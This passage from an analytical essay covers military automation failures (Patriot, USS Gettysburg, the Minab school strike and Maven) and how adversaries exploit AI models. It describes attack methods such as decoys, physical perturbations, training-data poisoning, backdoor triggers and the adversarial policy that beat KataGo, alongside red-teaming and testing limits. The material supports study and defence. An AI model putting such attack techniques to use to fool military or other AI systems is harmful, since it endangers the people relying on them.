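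Software played a larger part here than in the loss of the Tornado. It accepted a false track, and its design turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. The standby rule also contributed, because it left the launchers' status as the last barrier to an automatic launch. In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, safeguards can create new interactions like this.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He has a stake in the matter, since he had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. But he reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

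The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get permission, so Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Misidentification had also endangered Patriot crews when the crew of a US aircraft mistook a battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

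The Army later added checks to the chain of command and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made their training much longer. The Defense Science Board had recommended giving operators more control. Hawley was less optimistic about this remedy, and wrote that a badly trained crew makes an automated system effectively fully automatic.

### The Gettysburg and its missing IFF replies

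In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser's Aegis system tracked aircraft and helped control its weapons, but the captain made the decision to fire.

Link 16 and IFF, two systems that should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 is a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. IFF sometimes displayed old information or failed to match its replies with data from other sensors. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that crew members did not properly report these faults up the chain of command. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its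 crew had not helped plan the attack on Yemen that began that evening.

Air Force Times gives this sequence from the Navy's investigation, with times in UTC. The strikes launched at around 5 p.m. on 21 December. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the captain of the Gettysburg, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.

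While the jets were flying back, a new shift took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. Its members did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two returning F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

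The cruiser fired at both jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Rescuers later picked them up. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

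A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose that ten friendly jets approach the ship for every missile, that missiles never reply, and that 1% of jets fail to reply. There will then be one silent jet for every ten missiles, so a silent contact has a 91% chance of being a missile. If a fault on the ship hides the replies of half the jets, there will be about five silent jets for every missile, and the chance falls to 17%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a watch team that doesn't know about the fault can reasonably conclude that a silent contact is probably a missile when it is probably a friendly jet.

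Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators' finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they blamed the captain most heavily. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025. Navy officials described the accident as preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

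The Navy's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), leaves out the equipment. It attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a crew that did not challenge decisions forcefully enough. Yet an officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis. The software therefore deserves more blame than the summary suggests. It gave the crew a misleading picture, but it did not make them fire, and better reporting of the known faults could have warned them. The admiral who signed off on the investigation wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

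The published version omits many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully check how the Navy weighed these causes. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait* notes that IFF is also among the open questions about the 2026 shootdown of US jets over Kuwait.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

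Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 found that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target. If so, Maven did more than organise information about a target people had already chosen. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding but also notes that the unpublished Pentagon inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved.

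The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given bright paint and playgrounds, according to Just Security. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack and concluded that at least one US missile hit the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). By June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

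The explanation for the mistake comes from a preliminary military inquiry and unnamed officials. The inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and that the error came from old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target, and the label dated from when the building was part of the base. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If these accounts are right, the label was about ten years out of date. The error resembles concept drift because the correct label for the same location had changed.

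Why nobody corrected the label is less clear. In one account, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but others missed it, and the military's systems did not share information with one another. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry.

Three sources gave CNN a different explanation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. Both explanations could be true, since an alert may show that a record is old without showing what has changed. If the note never arrived, connecting the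 databases would help. If officials ignored the warnings, they would need a rule that stops a strike until someone has checked the intelligence.

### What part did AI play in Minab?

Some of the disagreement comes from treating Maven's object detectors, its other software and the language model Claude as a single "AI". Many early reports suggested that a chatbot had helped choose the school, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame.

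In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders gave a reason to doubt that AI was to blame. They said the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. This argument rests on normal practice and does not establish what happened in this case.

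It may also be compatible with Bloomberg's finding. Maven generates targets by comparing information from many sources, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases (Defense One, 2026). If the agency's record labelled the building as military, Maven could have recommended it without any error by its trained models. People would have made the original mistake by leaving the record unchanged, and the software would have passed it on. To show whether Maven did more than this, investigators would have to publish when the site first entered the target list, what Maven displayed about the record's age, and what the reviewers did with that information.

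The reported error in the Minab strike was an old database label. Even a perfect vehicle detector would not have corrected it, though a model that compared recent images of the site with the label might have. Maven's poor record in recognising objects, which Air Force Times mentions in an article that also discusses the school, therefore does little to explain the strike.

Speed is a better reason to suspect that the software contributed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, with Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams would have 72 minutes per target, so the number of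 reviewers matters as much as the number of targets.

A longer target list also contains more old records. If one record in 500 is dangerously out of date, a list of 100 targets will probably contain none, while a list of 1,000 will contain two on average. Faster software can therefore increase the number of mistaken strikes without being less accurate on any one target, unless checking increases too. But if planners had chosen the Minab site long before the war, lack of time on the first day would be a weaker explanation, because they could have checked the site in the years before.

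Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, we would need to know how carefully that person checked the target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of such decisions.

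An independent investigation of the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN findings reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late October. By then, a United Nations mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

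The Decoder reports that the military now hopes to use AI to close the gaps in its targeting systems. A program that compared each target with old notes and new images might have found the fence and the playgrounds. But it would have needed access to databases that were reportedly not connected, and someone would have had to act on its warning. According to CNN's sources, the Minab strike went ahead despite warnings that the intelligence was old.

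### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another incident during the war with Iran, a trained model itself reportedly made the error. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), citing a CNN investigation. The chatbot misidentified the material on board, and the resulting intelligence report said the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons.

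US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship but called off the operation after officials discovered the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The incident shows how a model's answer can lose its context as it moves through an organisation. The analyst knew that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest, but a commander who receives a finished intelligence report may not. Human checking caught the error, but only after forces had begun to prepare. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying. A human analyst might have made the same mistake if the cargo was equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, but the chatbot's error was much stranger if it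 was ordinary freight.

### What older systems can tell us about trained models

Hawley argues that much of the experience with older systems like Patriot applies to newer automation, above all the difficulty of preparing people to supervise a machine that is usually right. He suspects that supporters of newer automation dismiss such cases because they think "that old stuff doesn't apply". The base-rate calculation also applies to any classifier, so a trained model with an error rate of one in 10,000 would raise the same four false alarms in 41,000 friendly flights. Replacing Aegis with a trained model would not have repaired the Gettysburg's IFF, and a model that had learned to rely on IFF replies could have made the same mistake as the crew.

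We cannot learn from the older cases how often a trained model would be wrong, or in which conditions. A good model might have distinguished a landing Tornado from a missile using details that Patriot's rules ignored, but it might also have failed on an ordinary flight path missing from its training data. To find out, someone would have to run Patriot's rules and a trained model on the same radar recordings, including recordings of aircraft with faulty IFF.

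The RAF board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had matched and recommend narrowing them. To fix a similar error in a trained classifier, engineers would probably have to add examples of landing jets to its training data, retrain it and test it again on real missiles.

Accident reports also leave out the many times nothing went wrong. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, but nobody knows how many friendly aircraft a slower system under closer human control would have hit, or how many missiles it would have missed. The reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen, but comparing the risk of two systems would require counts of their successes, false alarms and missed targets in similar conditions, which armed forces rarely publish.

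## What changes when an enemy is trying to cause the failure?

As far as the public record shows, no enemy caused the faults behind the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, which were the failure of the Tornado's IFF and the loss of the Gettysburg's data link. An enemy who learned that such faults lead crews to fire on friendly aircraft could try to cause them deliberately and repeatedly.

### Average error and worst-case error

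Suppose the vehicle detector misses 5% of vehicles in ordinary scenes but 90% of those under one pattern of netting, which covers one vehicle in 1,000. Like the snow scenes in the summer footage, this netting is too rare to affect the test score much, and raises the overall miss rate only to about 5.1%. If the enemy discovers the weakness and puts this netting on every vehicle, the detector misses 90% of them.

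In symbols, let c be a condition, e(c) the model's error rate in that condition, and p(c) how often it occurs. Then

average error = Σ p(c) × e(c)

worst-case error = max e(c), for c in C

where C is the set of conditions the enemy can create. The weather sets p(c) without regard to e(c), so a rare weakness stays rare. An enemy can choose p(c), and has every reason to make the conditions with the highest error rates the most common. Test data in realistic proportions are right for estimating the average, but they do little to find the maximum.

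Games let researchers measure the gap. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even against an opponent who picks at random. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability as the average amount players could gain by switching to the best possible reply. It warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs.

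Two strong programs that perform about equally against other players can perform differently against an opponent trained to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a 28-point gap between two such programs in a card game, although the researchers trained that opponent only once per program.

A larger problem may also give an attacker more places to look for weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes experiments in which an attacker removed some of the options open to game-playing programs. A trained attacker had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a simplified form of poker with 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531.

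### How an enemy can create bad conditions

*AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates unintended failures from deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. The same weakness can lead to both. Smoke from a burning fuel depot may hide a truck by accident, and soldiers who notice this can light fires to hide other trucks.

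According to UNIDIR (2021), an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. An enemy can interfere with all four qualities, for example by using camouflage and jamming to make the data incomplete, or decoys and false signals to make them inaccurate. Popular Science describes a hypothetical autonomous scout that takes its position from a nearby phone mast and, when an enemy feeds it false data, marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

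Decoys can work even if the model performs as well as before. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers, and the model finds 90 of them but also mistakes half of all decoys for launchers. If the enemy puts out 400 decoys, the model marks 200 of them, so only 90 of the 290 objects it marks, or 31%, are real launchers. The army must then spend expensive munitions on cheap decoys or find another way to tell decoys from launchers.

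Small changes to real objects can also cause failures. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode read it as 85 and sped up. In another, a paper label that read "iPod" made a program identify an apple as an iPod, because the program used the writing as a shortcut. These were civilian systems from several years ago, so these particular tricks may no longer work.

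An enemy can also corrupt the data before a model learns from them. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) divides the handling of data into creation, collection, organisation and use, and an attacker might interfere at any of these stages without breaking into a computer. If Russia had parked dummies among the tanks in the satellite images that US staff used to retrain Maven, and the people labelling the images had mistaken them for real ones, the new model would have learned to identify dummies as tanks.

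An enemy can make a model fail without knowing anything about it. An army that starts moving ammunition by motorcycle because its trucks keep getting hit may also escape a detector trained on trucks. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) describes failures of autonomous systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Developers cannot predict the particular failure, but they can expect an enemy to hide, lie and change tactics.

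### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Players of the board game Go take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead through possible sequences of moves. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

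Researchers trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another attacker against the repaired program.

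This one instead built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that estimate could stay high for many moves after KataGo's position had become hopeless.

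The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It won only because it had found a blind spot that apparently no one had exploited in about three years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. A Go expert on the research team then learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

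A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is against more ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin therefore needed a head start to win, whereas an expert who knew KataGo's blind spot could beat it even after giving it one.

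### Attempts to repair the blind spot

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched very little. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

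Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program with a different kind of network. These are the results for attackers that used the ring trap:

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
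|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on examples of the trap, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures show that none of the defences held against an attacker that could adapt. They aren't a fair way to rank the defences, though, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attacker varied. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a new weakness. An attacker that tricked it into giving away two stones won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

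The nine rounds gave some protection. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the earlier attackers when it had enough search. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defence, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

KataGo's original network combines information from small patches of the board, which its developer had suggested might explain why it misjudged large rings. The alternative design, a vision transformer, can compare distant parts of the board directly, but the ring trap worked against it too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training a program against itself. An opponent with the same weakness has no reason to build a ring trap, so neither side learns to avoid one.

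In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two kinds of network in a more recent design, which reduced the old attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they used 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker against their program, and KataGo's first repair had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it.

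Tseng and colleagues found that, over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An army that can discover how an enemy is fooling its model may therefore be able to fix that weakness quickly, but it will have less success against tricks it hasn't seen.

### Results outside Go

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be unusually hard to attack, since an attacker has few legal moves and the programs play far better than people. Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results.

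*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on programs that play a fighting game. Those trained against a variety of opponents were generally harder to exploit, but a program trained to beat them still won more than half its fights against each one. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

Defensive training seems to work better when the attacker's options are limited. In one example from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), simulated robots received slightly falsified observations. Robots with ordinary training reached one of four goals, while robots trained against such attacks reached all four. But *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against attacks of one fixed strength gave little protection against much weaker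 or stronger ones, and that varying the strength during training helped. Developers have to guess the set C in the earlier formula, and the enemy may act outside it.

Repeated rounds of attack and defence may also never settle. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a wind-farm controller did very well with accurate data, but several attackers that falsified its sensor readings removed nearly all of its advantage over not steering the turbines. The researchers thought it likely that none of their training methods would reach a final, stable defence.

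### When two automated forces meet

An army can test its drones only against its own model of the enemy's air defences, because the enemy keeps the real software secret and may update it the night before an attack. The enemy has the same problem with the drones. Neither side can therefore test how the two systems really behave together until they meet.

Two opposing systems can escalate a conflict even when neither is faulty. Suppose each side's software responds to the other's activity, such as radar use or drone launches, with 1.1 times as much of its own. In testing, each side assumed an opponent that responds with only 0.8 times as much. A full exchange, with one reply from each side, would then multiply activity by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and ten exchanges would reduce it by about 72%. When the real systems meet, each exchange multiplies activity by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, and ten exchanges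 raise it almost sevenfold. If each reply takes a second, that increase takes 20 seconds.

Systems can also mispredict each other's actions without any hostile intent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trained agent had learned to rely on agents always moving around each other clockwise. When it was paired with a partner that had not learned this, each acted as if the other would get out of the way, and neither made progress. Two unmanned patrol boats from rival navies could make the same mistake in a narrow strait, where a collision might look like an attack.

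### The 2010 flash crash

There is no documented case of two automated armed forces escalating in this way, so writers on the subject often use a stock market crash as an example. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon after. US regulators traced the fall to an investor's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program based its selling speed on recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Other researchers dispute how much that program contributed, but few doubt that interactions between automated traders made the fall worse.

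In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asks whether there could be a "flash war", in which systems interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. Trading programs are a fair comparison in that separate organisations wrote them, kept them secret from one another and let them react faster than people could follow. But trading programs interacted every day, so their owners had far more experience of how they affected one another than rival armies would have with their systems.

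The comparison with financial markets fails in other respects. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped to end the fall. Regulators later added circuit breakers that stop trading in a single share when its price moves too quickly. Scharre (2018) points out in Foreign Policy that battlefields have no such fail-safes. No regulator has authority over both armies, and no one can reverse a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades that afternoon.

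Some differences between war and financial markets make war less prone to a sudden crash. Ships, aircraft and ground drones take minutes or hours to move, and they run out of ammunition. A clash between two drone units does not automatically affect every other unit, whereas a falling price reaches all traders at once. War is most like a market in missile defence and cyber operations, where people have the least time to react.

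The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military version of the circuit breaker that exchanges use to halt trading. It would automatically restrict AI systems when fighting becomes more intense than a preset limit. An exchange's breaker stops both buyers and sellers, but an army's would restrict only its own systems. An enemy who knew the limit could deliberately intensify the fighting past it, then attack while those systems were restricted. A breaker that limits new attacks but leaves missile defence running would be harder to abuse this way.

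### What limits the enemy

The Go attackers played against exact copies of KataGo and learned the result of every game. A real enemy rarely has a copy of the model. The enemy also can't easily tell which tricks work, since it may not find out whether a drone missed a truck because of the netting or a cracked lens. A captured drone could supply a copy, but the next software update may make that copy outdated.

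Secrecy is only a partial defence, though. Without further training, the attacker that had learned to beat KataGo won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but human players who understood the attacker's strategy could adapt it to beat a range of Go programs.

A RAND report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. They require a lot of knowledge about the model, and many depend on access that an enemy would not have. Combining different sensors reduces the risk further, since a painted pattern that fools a camera may not affect a radar. But RAND also notes that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide something without targeting the AI, so its findings are not a reason to worry less about smoke, nets and dummies.

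Human observers fall for such deceptions too, as an article in Communications of the ACM on the weaknesses of deep learning points out. Before the D-Day landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where the invasion would come. An army that gives up AI can still be deceived, so the useful comparison is how often armies are deceived with and without AI, and how much damage follows.

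People and models may also fail in different ways. The ring trap beat a superhuman program but not an amateur, and a novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. Soldiers can warn each other about a new decoy by radio, but a model stays vulnerable until engineers correct it. Once the engineers have a correction that works, they can send it to every drone within radio range faster than an army can retrain its soldiers.

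## How much can testing show before a weapon is used?

An army that can send a correction to every drone within radio range can spread a faulty one as quickly as a good one, so it has to test each correction first. How much the tests show depends on their number and on how closely they resemble the fighting.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a drone attacks the right target in every one of n trials. It may still have a fault, since a drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks has a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

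(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20. Lower rates need far more trials, as the table shows for an army that can run 20 live trials a day:

| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 days |
| 1% | 300 | 15 days |
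| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 450,000 | 1.35 million | 185 years |

The last row gives the error rate Patriot would have needed over Iraq for 99 out of 100 alarms to be real. No army could confirm that a system meets that rate through live trials alone.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bound after 300 trials is about 1.6% rather than 1%. Engineers will want to fix whatever went wrong, but the 300 trials were run on the system as it was before the fix.

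The formula also requires independent trials. Three hundred video frames of one truck, or 300 flights over the same test range on one clear morning, are closer to one trial than to 300.

Above all, the bound covers only the mix of conditions in the trials. If six of the 300 trials took place in snow and none failed, the results are compatible with a failure rate in snow of up to 39%. For a condition that never came up, the trials give no bound. A condition that occurs in one mission in 1,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from 300 trials, yet an army that flies 10,000 missions will meet it about ten times.

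### Testing combinations of conditions

Testers trying to cover the conditions systematically might choose four settings for each of ten factors: weather, light, terrain, season, flying height, target type, camouflage, jamming, camera damage and civilian traffic. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes each, testing every combination once would take about 20 years of work around the clock.

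Pairwise testing is a common shortcut in software engineering. It relies on the assumption that most faults need only one or two particular settings to appear, so testers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. With three factors and two settings each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Light | Air | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Bare |
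| 2 | Day | Smoke | Snow |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Snow |
| 4 | Night | Smoke | Bare |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in one of the rows. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four settings each form 45 pairs of factors. Each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 720 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

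Pairwise tests would have caught the failure in the earlier robot experiment, in which a robot coped with each of two changes alone but rarely with both. They can miss a fault that appears only when three settings occur together. The four tests above, for example, never combine night, smoke and snow. In the larger example there are 7,680 combinations of three settings, and 30 tests can cover at most 47% of them.

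Pairwise testing also suits ordinary software better than a weapon in the field, because ordinary software usually fails every time the conditions for a fault are present. If smoke and snow together make a drone miss one target in five, a single test of that pair has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. Testers can also choose the wrong settings, such as 30% brightness for a model that fails at 15%. And pairwise testing can't help with a factor that nobody listed, such as the radiators that an infrared sensor mistakes for people.

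### What each kind of test can find

Developers usually start by testing the model on data held out from training. Random samples reveal little about new conditions, but testers can learn more from the same footage by holding out a whole winter or region. The drop in score then gives a rough idea of how the model copes with one kind of novelty. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommends separate scores for important or under-represented groups in the data and, where available, the use of independent data from the place of use. For the vehicle detector, a separate score for snow would have shown that it scored 40% in those conditions, despite its 94% average.

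In a stress test, engineers degrade the model's inputs, for instance by darkening the video or dropping frames, until the model fails. This locates the edge of its operating envelope for kinds of damage they already know about. The test can also reveal an unforeseen limit, such as the model suddenly failing in light that people would find only dim. But smoke that a graphics program adds to a picture may affect a model differently from real smoke from burning oil.

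Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, note in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties, whereas a physical system needs few test conditions. A simulator can also combine conditions in ways no planner would have thought of, but it can only use conditions its designers included.

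Thirty thousand simulated runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, but only in the simulator. Testers can check how well this result applies to the real world by recreating their live trials in the simulator and comparing the results. If a drone failed in 12 of 60 live trials but in only 3 of the 60 simulated copies, the simulator is leaving out something that matters, and testers have little reason to trust its 30,000 clean runs. If the results match, they have some reason to trust the simulator for conditions like those of the live trials, but much less reason to trust it for a jungle or a blizzard where nobody has flown the drone.

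Live trials include conditions nobody thought to simulate, such as dust in a lens mount or interference from a neighbouring unit's radio. A trial in a heated town might have uncovered the radiator problem by accident. But live trials are slow and expensive, and safety rules exclude much of what makes war confusing, including real civilians. Browne and Bailey warn against reading too much into a successful demonstration. The US military rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale. An AI system can reach level 7, which means a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution.

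Red teams try to make the system fail. They look for the worst case instead of the average, so they may find in a week a weakness that 30,000 random trials would miss. In Sandia's method, they examine the computers and data links around the model, the model's performance gaps, and its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The method rates access to the training and test data as critical. The final report must list what the team could not assess and the risks this leaves.

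A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence. Its failed attempts are not a random sample, so no formula like 3/n can turn them into a bound on the failure rate. Players and researchers used KataGo for about three years before anyone found the ring trap. An enemy can also hide a weakness deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps a pattern painted on a roof. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It recommends keeping attackers away from the data and monitoring the model's performance in use. Testers can plant a backdoor themselves to check whether the monitoring detects the resulting failures.

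Monitoring in use is the only method that tests a weapon in the war itself, including conditions nobody foresaw, but the first warning may be a strike on the wrong target. The 3/n formula implies that an army needs about 3/p uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the probability of failure in each use. A fault that affects one attack in 20 will probably appear within 60 attacks, while one that affects one attack in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 5,000. Someone also has to find out what each drone hit, which is hard when the target is behind enemy lines.

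### Why updates weaken earlier evidence

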